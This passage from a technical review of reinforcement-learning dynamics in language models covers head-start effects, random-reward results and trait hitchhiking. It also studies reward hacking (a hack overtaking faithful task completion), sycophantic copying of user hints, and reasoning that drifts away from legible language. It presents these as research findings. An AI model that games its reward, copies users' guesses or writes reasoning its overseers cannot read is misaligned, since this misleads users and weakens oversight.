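If B does earn more, it eventually overtakes A. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the probability of every option that earns less than the highest reward goes to zero, whatever the starting point. Training therefore favors A early on because of its head start, and B later because of its higher reward. A run that stops before B overtakes A can leave the model with a strong preference for the slightly worse method.

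Geodesic illustrates this with a model that can either complete tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns the reward. When the two start out equally likely, the policy moves toward the hack. When the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first. If training continues long enough, it then moves toward the hack anyway, because that has become the main way left to earn more reward.

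### What the persona experiment tests

Barzdukas and colleagues accompany their proof with the experiment described earlier, in which training on A questions raised the share of "Alice" answers from about 50% to almost 100%. They created the initial mixture by fine-tuning on 1,500 example answers built from 375 multiple-choice questions. They then ran GRPO for up to 500 steps on 480 questions, with eight rollouts per question, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name.

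Alice and Bob did not earn the same reward, so this is not an arbitrary preference hardening by itself. Bob refused the A questions and earned nothing, so training reinforced the name that came with correct answers. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, the model became Bob. If training had only amplified a head start, it would have favored whichever name was more common at the start, regardless of the label on the questions.

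A variant that replaced the names with languages shows even more clearly that reward decided the outcome. The model answered B questions when it reasoned in Chinese, and refused them, earning no reward, when it reasoned in English. Before reinforcement learning, it reasoned in English on most B questions and in Chinese on 42%. Afterwards it reasoned in Chinese on 97%, even with a KL penalty of 0.04.

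Another of their experiments happens to include two equally suitable behaviors. They mixed three policies that answer questions up to a cutoff year and refuse later ones. The policies with 2024, 2025 and 2026 cutoffs supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples. They then trained on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies answer. The 2025 policy rose to 81% of all responses. If the fine-tuned model had reproduced the 15-to-5 ratio, its share of the responses that answered grew from about 75% to at least 81%.

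Amplification would produce a change in this direction, but the result is weak evidence for it. The fine-tuning data contained three times as many examples of the 2025 policy, so the model may have answered more accurately under it, which would have made the rewards unequal. The change is also small enough that a slightly different initial ratio could explain much of it.

GX-Chen and colleagues came closer to a true tie in an experiment that rewarded the numbers 1 and 2 equally. Most runs settled on the number the model had favored before training, as we would expect if training amplifies existing preferences.

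A direct test would give a model a trait that has no effect on reward, vary how often the trait appears before training, and compare how often it appears afterward. Geodesic proposes such an experiment, in which the trait could be a habit such as calling software bugs "goblins". Comparing starting rates of 55% and 45% over many seeds would show whether the initial majority usually grows. Repeating the comparison on easy and hard problems would test the more specific prediction that the majority grows most where the model has the most left to learn.

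## When chance decides which behavior is reinforced

If methods A and B earn the same reward and start out exactly equally likely, the average update favors neither. But an actual update depends on a handful of rollouts, and often one method appears in more of the correct ones. That method gets more reinforcement, which makes it more likely to appear in the next group too. Chance can therefore create a preference in a model that had none, or reverse a slight one. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

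### How one group of rollouts can start a preference

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time by method A and 5% by method B, and fails otherwise. If each option has its own logit, an update changes that logit by the learning rate times the sum of the advantages of its rollouts, divided by the group size. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct, and it uses A. Its advantage is +2.65. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds of A against B rise by 0.1 × 2.65 / 8 = 0.033, and the split among correct answers moves from 50/50 to 50.8/49.2. At these success rates, about half of all groups contain unequal numbers of A and B solutions, so about half of all updates move the split toward A or B.

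These steps add up to a random walk, and the head-start effect from the previous section widens any gap the walk creates. By the time the model solves the problem 90% of the time, the typical split (one standard deviation from even) is about 65/35 in favor of one method or the other. Without the head-start effect, it would be about 55/45.

Under the same approximation, a model that starts at 55/45 in favor of A would end up favoring B by chance in about 8% of runs. For a model that starts at 50/50, cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduces the typical split to about 58/42, as does using 32 rollouts per group instead of eight.

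Large batches weaken the effect much further if many prompts share the same choice. With batches of 128 prompts that all affect one shared preference, the typical split at 90% success would be only 51/49. If each prompt has its own preference instead, that preference has no time to build up in a training run that uses every prompt once. Chance should therefore matter most when batches are small, or when so few rollouts succeed that a handful of them determine the update.

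Chance can also shift the split between two methods that share the same risk of a later slip, even though the average push is zero in that case, as the previous section showed. If a group happens to contain more slips under B, the update makes B less likely. With groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.1, a single update from an even split typically moves the log-odds by 0.035. If every group contains both right and wrong answers, the typical split is 59/41 after 100 updates and nearly 75/25 after 1,000.

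### The comparison with genetic drift

Biologists call a similar process neutral genetic drift. Two variants of a gene may be equally good for survival but, by luck, leave different numbers of copies in the next generation. In a finite population, one variant eventually disappears. The chance that a variant takes over equals its current share, so a variant that makes up 55% of the copies has a 55% chance of taking over.

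In the example above, a method that starts at 55% does better than it would under neutral drift. It finishes ahead in about 92% of runs because the average update favors the leader, while neutral drift favors neither variant. Neutral drift also continues as long as both variants exist, whereas training on a problem stops changing the split once every rollout succeeds.

Genetic drift and random rewards also differ at extreme splits. Drift reduces the expected variety at any mixture of two variants, and a lost variant stays lost unless a mutation recreates it. A softmax policy, by contrast, never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues calculated that, without clipping, random rewards on a choice between two options lower entropy on average while each option has a probability between about 18% and 82%. When the split is more lopsided, they raise it on average. Chance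 alone can therefore move a preference far from even, but it doesn't steadily push the preference all the way to certainty.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses ideas from population genetics, but it models selection. It predicted changes during reinforcement learning more accurately by combining a behavior's share of the rollouts with its average advantage, as an ordinary policy gradient step does. The report also compares predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs. Such predictions would fail if chance decided most outcomes, but they concern behaviors that the reward targets. Chance has more influence on behaviors that the reward neither favors nor penalizes.

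### Geodesic's simulations

In July 2026, Geodesic simulated this process for a policy with three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. The simulations used RLOO, an algorithm equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Twenty runs started from the same policy, in which the two good actions were equally likely. Under the exact average gradient, the two would have stayed equally likely in every run. With sampled rollouts, the runs ended with very different mixtures, and once a run had begun to favor one action, later updates usually strengthened that preference.

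Geodesic compared training with small batches and a high learning rate to training with larger batches, a lower learning rate and more steps. The final policies varied less in the second setting because its updates stayed closer to the average gradient.

Chance also matters when the rewards differ. Geodesic reran its example of a faithful solution (reward 0.8) and a hack (reward 1) with sampled rollouts, small batches and large steps, starting from four different mixtures. The final policies from some starting points spread widely between the two solutions after the same number of steps. From some mixtures, a policy following the average gradient would still have been solving the task faithfully when training stopped, but with sampling, a few early hacks were sometimes enough to send a run toward the hack instead.

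One training run that goes well is therefore limited evidence that the same recipe will work again. Geodesic suggests studying whether developers could inspect the first few steps and discard runs that start badly, but has not tested this on language models.

### Correct methods that a group misses

A rare method can also become less likely because it is missing from a group of sampled answers. If the model uses method B in 10% of its answers, 43% of groups of eight will contain no B. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed how an update affects such a method. They call training "moderate sharpening" if no correct method becomes less likely, and "over-sharpening" if any does.

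With unlimited samples and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by exp(A/β), where A is its advantage, and rescales the results to add up to one. Correct methods share the same positive advantage, so they all gain. For a group of G rollouts, Fan and colleagues replace the multiplier with

exp(N A / (βG))

where N is the number of times the option appears in the group. An option that doesn't appear has a multiplier of 1. If the other multipliers raise the total above one, rescaling then lowers its probability, even if it is correct.

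Suppose the model uses A 50% of the time and B 10%, both always correct, and fails in the other 40%. A group of eight contains five A solutions and three failures. With β = 1, which is much larger than usual but keeps the numbers readable, the formulas give:

| | Before | Unlimited samples | This group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50% | 77% | 70% |
| Method B | 10% | 15% | 8.6% |
| Failure | 40% | 8% | 21% |

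Fan and colleagues prove that the missing methods always lose probability if every correct option in the group is more likely than every wrong one. This condition is common once a model performs well on a problem. They describe the formula as a target that one gradient step moves toward but doesn't reach.

Chance explains only part of this loss. Even with an infinitely large group, the finite-group formula still lowers B slightly in the example, to 9.8%. The formula gives frequent methods larger multipliers, so it includes the head-start effect as well as the effect of missing a method by chance. The comparison between the two right-hand columns therefore overstates the effect of small group size alone.

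The paper's other mechanism, semantic coupling, could spread such a loss to related problems through shared weights. Fan and colleagues assume that the update raises the methods in the group more than other methods, on both the original problem and the related one. A correct method missing from that group can then become less likely on a related problem that wasn't in the batch.

A small classification task illustrates this. A model trained only on the class "Persian" became less accurate on "Siamese", a related class left out of training. Accuracy fell faster when the classes were more strongly coupled, as the theory predicts, but also when the groups were larger. Larger groups make a single update depend less on chance, but they evidently don't keep behaviors that training never samples from becoming less likely.

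### Random rewards and code reasoning

In the best-known experiment with uninformative rewards, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025, *Spurious Rewards*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Changing the chance of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% affected the speed of the improvement more than its size.

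The model also changed how it solved problems. Before training, about 65% of its answers included Python code, which it wrote as part of its reasoning but couldn't run. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% did. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

The increase in code can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy had stayed the same both with and without code, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The remaining 10 points or so must have come from greater accuracy with code, without code, or both.

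This looks like a preference hardening without any reward advantage. Shao and colleagues saw code reasoning rise consistently. Luck alone is a poor explanation because it should make code reasoning less common about as often as it makes it more common. A bias toward what the model already did is needed to explain the consistent rise.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this bias to clipping. Random rewards raise and lower the probability of every habit about equally often, but the clipping asymmetry described earlier limits the increases more for rare habits, so on balance, training favors common ones. They add that the effect depends heavily on the model. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the same useful habit for training to amplify.

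### Tests of the clipping explanation

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, the opposite of what the clipping explanation predicts. Entropy rose in the unclipped runs. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

They also estimated that the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That alone does not rule out clipping as the cause, because a random signal partly cancels from step to step. Its total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent bias adds up in direct proportion to the number of steps. At a ratio of 17, the bias would catch up after about 290 steps, roughly the length of the original experiment. The improvement in runs without clipping is stronger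 evidence against it.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because these models produce fewer wrong answers that can be rewarded by chance. Results from a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model support the link between model strength and reduced damage. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little.

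Their formula does not explain why accuracy rises, though. It defines damage as the reinforcement that correct answers lose compared with training on true rewards. On average, they lose all of it, however many correct answers the group contains. Random rewards therefore neither reinforce nor discourage correct answers on average, so something else must turn the noise into higher accuracy.

### Contamination and low baselines

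Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, cites a test in which models had to complete each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of using general reasoning.

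Results on newer problems partly fit this objection. Shao and colleagues measured a 10.2-point gain on AIME 2024 with random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than true labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers, including Shao and colleagues', compared their trained models with baselines that were too low. Better prompting alone can raise a model's score, so part of an apparent gain may reflect a poor prompt before training. Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that an irrelevant one could sometimes produce a high initial score. The two objections don't account for the rise in code reasoning, but they make it harder to tell how much that rise improved the model's mathematics.

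Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the leaked-benchmark problem by generating new arithmetic questions. They tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. One version, from the beginning of mid-training, a stage that adds carefully chosen, task-focused data, started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points when trained with random rewards. Four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain.

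In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same rollouts and rewards. They repeated this 16 times with new random rewards. On responses written by the earlier version, that version's best run ended at 9.5%. The later version's best run reached 80%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. The result of any one run depended heavily on the random rewards, and the model's starting state determined how high a lucky run could score.

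The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random questions had no correct answers to learn, so training must have strengthened a general way of responding that the instruction triggered.

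These experiments are closer to finite-sample lock-in than the original experiment because runs from the same starting point diverged widely. However, they measured accuracy rather than a neutral trait, and the large gains did not recur reliably. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

### Sixty runs from one starting model

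In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) observed differences in traits rather than accuracy. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times, with a different random seed each time. Every run started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts were questions about AI risk, moral dilemmas and the model itself. Each run had 600 steps, with four prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt.

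After each answer, the model was asked what reward from 0 to 9 it would give, with no criteria stated, and its number became the answer's reward. Half of the runs used a neutral grading question, while in the other half the model was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, while others expressed bliss, spoke as a Party loyalist or produced strings of hyphenated words. One habit was to declare the answer "a full Band 10/10", apparently to earn a better grade. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, but trained versions called themselves anything from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

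Within each half of the experiment, the starting model, the prompts and the follow-up question were the same, so randomness during training must have set the runs apart. But the experiment does not show that chance alone made the differences grow. The model graded its own answers to set the reward, so training also changed the grader. If a few lucky ratings early on made the model slightly more mystical, it might have started to rate mystical answers more highly. Those answers would then have earned higher rewards, reinforcing the trait in addition to any lock-in from sampling.

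The ratings were also crude at first. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade 248 of its own answers, it gave a single number only 71 times, and 42 of those were 9s. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most design choices separately. Many trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious are weak evidence of a coherent persona. Repeating the runs with the original model as a fixed grader would show how much of the divergence came from the changing rewards.

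### Language drift

Ordinary RLVR doesn't constrain how a model words its reasoning, as long as the final answer is right. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output, averaged over prompts. They prove that this divergence has no upper limit when only correct answers are rewarded, so a model's reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without losing any reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits the divergence because it trains the model to match fixed example texts, including their reasoning.

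The proof covers every sequence of models whose average reward never falls, so it shows which changes are possible without lowering that reward, but not which changes gradient updates will produce. Sullivan and Koller note that reinforcement learning may tend to find solutions close to the original model. They expect drift mainly on tasks that the model can't solve with its existing behavior, since searching for new behavior may also turn up new ways of writing.

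Another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems states that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't prove that better reasoning must become harder to read, because their definition of drift includes changes in final answers. A model that becomes certain of the right answer gives every other answer a probability near zero, and this alone makes the divergence grow without limit. They acknowledge that the reasoning text could stay the same, but argue that its meaning would then have changed on problems that people get wrong.

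To test their predictions, they trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on GSM8K, with five seeds for each training method. They measured drift by testing how legible the solutions were. Three other language models read part of a solution, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. They repeated the test with the other four seeds as readers to see whether runs had developed a shared way of writing. The table shows the difference in legibility between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning, summed up over solutions cut off at different points. Negative values mean that the RLVR models' solutions were harder to read.

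| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller conclude that the Llama and Gemma runs each drifted in a different direction. Qwen was the exception. Before training, it already reached the right answer in about 61% of cases but often continued with further questions. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering, so it needed less new behavior. Its five runs could read one another more easily after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning.

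The results for Llama and Gemma fit the idea that chance sends a free trait in different directions, but the runs may instead have all become confusing in similar ways, since outside models also had more trouble following these solutions. The RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma were also less accurate readers than the fine-tuned ones, though this concern is less serious because comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result. Supervised fine-tuning also sets a high standard for mutual legibility because it trained all five seeds to imitate the same texts.

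A more direct test would be to count particular words or constructions in each run and check whether different ones became common under different seeds. Sullivan and Koller tested only small models on one dataset, and the drift they observed was much milder than the illegible reasoning sometimes found in frontier models.

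## When a trait is correlated with correct answers

A trait can become more common during training without helping to earn the reward, as long as it tends to appear in answers that are correct for some other reason. Suppose that answers to the two-number problem are correct 90% of the time if the model checks its result and 60% of the time if it doesn't, whichever method it uses. The model checks 60% of its solutions by method A but only 40% of those by method B. A's answers are then correct 78% of the time and B's 72%, so training favors A even though only the check matters. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

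Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking. It can occur even when the reward measures exactly what the developers want, unlike reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. Soubki and colleagues compare it to what happened after the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

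### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 for how the average of a characteristic changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for a model in training:

1. Let s be a trait's score for a response. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, s is 1 or 0, and its average T is the trait rate.
2. An update changes each response's probability from π_old to π_new. Let ω = π_new / π_old. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to one.
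3. The average of any quantity under the new policy equals the average of ω times that quantity under the old policy.
4. If the score itself changes by Δs, the new trait level is the old-policy average of ω(s + Δs).
5. Subtracting the old trait level, and using the fact that ω averages 1, gives

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

E stands for the average under the old policy. The first term, selection, is positive when the update raises the probability of responses with high scores. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given response. This term is zero for traits of the text, since a response in English is in English whichever checkpoint produced it. It matters for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change the activity that the same text produces.

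The table shows the result of applying the equation to the checking example, with the four kinds of answer as separate options and one very large natural gradient step (η = 1, with advantages not divided by the standard deviation).

| Kind of answer | Share before | Correct | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a check | 33% | 90% | 1.145 | 37.8% |
| A without a check | 22% | 60% | 0.849 | 18.7% |
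| B with a check | 18% | 90% | 1.145 | 20.6% |
| B without a check | 27% | 60% | 0.849 | 22.9% |

ω depends only on whether an answer passes the check, but answers that pass use A more often than answers that fail. The covariance between ω and the use of A is 0.015, so A's share rises from 55% to 56.5%.

If training continues this way, unchecked answers disappear and the checked ones keep their ratio of 33 to 18, which leaves A at 65%. The hitchhiking ends there because A has no accuracy advantage once every answer includes a check. The ordinary gradient would raise A's share further, because checked answers by A are already more common than checked answers by B.

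For small natural gradient steps, ω is approximately 1 + ηA, where A is now the advantage, so a trait rate q changes by about η q(1 − q) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the trait. This is the formula for a small reward advantage from an earlier section. The Price equation is the same whether a trait makes answers correct or only accompanies correct answers.

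### Surprisal and the change in entropy

Entropy can also be treated as a trait level. The surprisal of a response, −ln π(y | x), is high for unlikely responses, and its average is the entropy of the whole response. An update changes the surprisal of each response by −ln ω, so the transmission term is the average of −ω ln ω. That is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy to the new one, and therefore

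ΔH = Cov(ω, −ln π_old) − KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

This result was derived for this reference, since Soubki and colleagues don't apply their equation to entropy. It is exact for a step of any size. In the checking example, the entropy of the choice among the four kinds of answer falls by 0.017 nats, of which the covariance contributes 0.006 and the divergence 0.011. With a step a tenth as large, the covariance would contribute about 0.0006 and the divergence about 0.0001, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the step size. In the limit of small steps, only the covariance remains, which is the result of Cui and colleagues.

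The same ratios ω determine how entropy and every trait of the text change. If responses with a trait are typically more probable than those without it, reinforcing the trait tends to lower entropy. In the example, checked answers are slightly more probable on average, so reinforcing them lowers entropy and incidentally favors method A.

The divergence term also limits how fast trait rates can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, no trait rate can change in one step by more than the square root of half the divergence. In the example, that limit is 7.4 percentage points. The share of answers with a check rises by almost exactly that much, while method A, which hitchhikes, gains only 1.5 points.

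Over all of training, the example's entropy would fall from 1.36 to 0.65 nats. Most of this comes from losing the unchecked answers, and the preference for A hardens only from 55/45 to 65/35. A large loss of entropy therefore allows hitchhiking but doesn't determine how much any one trait will spread.

### Copying the user's hints

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality determined each response's chance of a reward, and a trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in every case.

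They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options. The prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and control runs had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight rollouts per question, and used neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

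The trait was sycophancy, here meaning that a wrong hint pulls the model's answer toward the suggested option. Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 test questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. Their score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. The score is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them. A model that always answers "B" also scores 0, so a preference for one letter doesn't count as sycophancy.

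A short calculation shows when copying should be reinforced. Suppose the model ignores the hint at first, answers correctly with probability c, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. When the hint is right, agreeing with it is the same as being correct, and the covariance between the two is c(1 − c). When the hint is wrong, agreeing is always a mistake, and the covariance is −c(1 − c)/3. If hints are right with probability h, the average is

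c(1 − c)(4h − 1)/3

This is zero at h = 25%, the rate of random guessing among four options. The table uses an invented starting accuracy of 40%.

| Hints correct | Covariance of agreement and correctness | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | +0.08 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | +0.16 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | +0.21 | 2 of 3 |

Copying took hold only where hints were better than chance, which fits the sign of the covariance. But four of the nine runs with useful hints did not end up copying. Within each seed, the questions were the same in all conditions, so the correlation evidently allowed copying to develop but did not guarantee it. Chance can produce this kind of difference between seeds when a trait reinforces itself.

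Copying was also a poor strategy in the long run. A model that always copied hints with 50% accuracy would earn an average reward of 0.5, while models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Copying would be hard to unlearn, because if all eight rollouts copy the same hint, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Hitchhiking can thus leave a model relying on a cue that was useful only before it learned the task.

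Soubki and colleagues calculated the selection term for each update from sampled responses and added up the results. The total differed from the measured change in sycophancy by less than 0.016 in every condition, averaged over seeds. Since the Price equation is an identity, this agreement confirms that the sampling was accurate enough, but it isn't evidence for a particular theory of why the model became sycophantic. It's more informative that a correct reward on a simple task could produce strong sycophancy in a small model, at least when the hints were often right.

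### Features inside the network

A second experiment tracked traits that don't appear directly in the text. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied one with 32,768 features to layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and scored each response by a feature's highest activation.

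Before training, they chose 15 features. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers (about 0.25 to 0.27 in the sample used to choose them), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five had correlations close to zero. They then trained the model on GSM8K with GRPO for 20 updates, changing only the layers after layer 12. A given text therefore kept the same feature scores throughout, so only selection could change the features' averages.

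Features positively correlated with correctness generally became more active, and negatively correlated features became less active. Features with near-zero correlations mostly kept the same level of activity, with some temporary changes. For the ten correlated features, the estimated change at each update correlated at 0.98 with the separately measured change.

The features stopped changing after about three to five updates, although the share of correct training answers kept rising, from 16% near the start to 63% near the end. This may be because, as in the checking example, a hitchhiking trait stops spreading once the behavior it accompanies has become nearly universal. Soubki and colleagues didn't label the features, so the behaviors they represented are unknown.

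When training could change every layer, the average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for the five positively correlated features and 2% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature became less active in the first three updates even though training favored the responses in which it was active. Selection raised its average by about 0.10, but the same text now activated it less, which lowered the average by about 0.15.

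The estimates for those first updates were imprecise because the policy moved so far that, after weighting by ω, the 512 sampled responses were worth only 6 to 12 independent ones. New samples from the later checkpoint confirmed that the two effects had opposite signs, though not all the magnitudes matched. Someone tracking one fixed internal direction could therefore mistake a change in how the network represents a trait for a change in how often the trait appears.

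### One answer format out of several

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) followed a trait from pretraining through RLVR. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and collections of solved problems with recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

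They then trained the models on GSM8K questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO, the algorithm that introduced clipping. In every mixture they tried, the model moved quickly toward the format of a single collection. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the training questions, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest.

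The most accurate format usually won, but there were exceptions:

| Model and solved problems in pretraining | Winning format | Winner's share before RL | Was it the most accurate before RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | 28%, against 62% for the other format | Yes |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar to the first row, so the larger share | No |
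| 1B, all three collections | Ordinary language | The smallest of the three | No |

In the first row, higher accuracy overcame a much smaller starting share. In the second, doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data reversed the outcome, even though the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. The second model ended with lower accuracy than the first, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode.

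The format is a property of the text, so by the Price equation the winning format must have had a positive covariance with ω over the whole run. But ω includes everything that changes a response's probability, not just its reward. In the second row, the more common format may have gained from its head start, which can outweigh a lower success rate early in training. A head start can't explain the third row, where the rarest format won. More likely, the larger model became more accurate in ordinary language during training. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models are better at answering correctly in that format.

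The third row also shows how a forecast based on initial success rates can fail. Such forecasts would work better if success rates stayed constant. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that different patterns of reasoning kept fairly stable success rates during training, and that RL improved performance mainly by changing how often the model used each pattern. Whether initial accuracy predicts which way of answering becomes dominant may therefore depend on how much the model can still improve at each one.

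With a KL penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model trained on the three-collection mixture still preferred the TinyGSM format but continued to write some answers in ordinary language. Its final accuracy was about the same, and its pass@64 stayed stable instead of declining. Runs with GRPO also settled on one format, though less smoothly. Repeatedly fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers caused only a mild shift in format, but produced lower accuracy than PPO.

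RL also made smaller habits more uniform. Before RL, a model that Zhao and colleagues had trained only on TinyGSM used both single and double quotation marks around the text that describes a function. During RL, it settled on one kind. The quotation marks don't affect what the code computes, so this is one of the clearest examples of a neutral trait becoming uniform. The experiment doesn't show whether that kind became dominant because it was correlated with more accurate code, because it was more common before RL, or by chance.

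### The language of the reasoning

A model's reasoning can settle on one language in the same way. Researchers call it cross-lingual collapse when a model trained on problems in one language starts to reason in another that was more common in its pretraining data. In the Llama experiment described earlier, training on Ukrainian problems moved the answers almost entirely into English. A large majority of the answers were in Ukrainian at first, so a head start would have favored Ukrainian. A positive covariance between answering in English and being correct fits the result better.

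The covariance alone doesn't show how much English itself contributed to the correct answers. Llama may calculate more reliably in English, which would give English a real reward advantage. English answers may also contain more complete working, in which case training reinforces English partly because it accompanies that working. One could separate these explanations by instructing the model to write the same steps in each language and comparing the accuracy.

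In the language version of the persona experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the connection was artificial. Chinese accompanied the willingness to answer the training questions but gave no advantage in answering them. Both cases involve a language that the model could already use, unlike the new ways of writing that Sullivan and Koller studied.

### Forecasts, causes and penalties

The Price equation requires both the old and the new policy, so it can account for a change only after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting mechanism and note that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the policy and the covariances change. A trait's initial correlation with reward can suggest which way the trait will shift, as it did for most of the internal features. That prediction can also be wrong, as it was for the one-billion-parameter model in *Echo Chamber*.

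Forecasting may be easier when the training data are fixed in advance than in RLVR, where the model generates its own training data, which change as the policy does. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They predicted how the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct would change from the dataset alone, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

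The equation also doesn't identify causes. A positive covariance could reflect reward, clipping, chance or an update to a different prompt, because all of these affect ω. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it across several RL pipelines. It is meant to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address them. Apollo also argues that quantitative measurements would give researchers a shared way to test the mostly qualitative arguments about how traits change.

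If a harmful trait does spread, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λs

Here s is the trait's score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They propose this as one possible remedy but haven't tested it.

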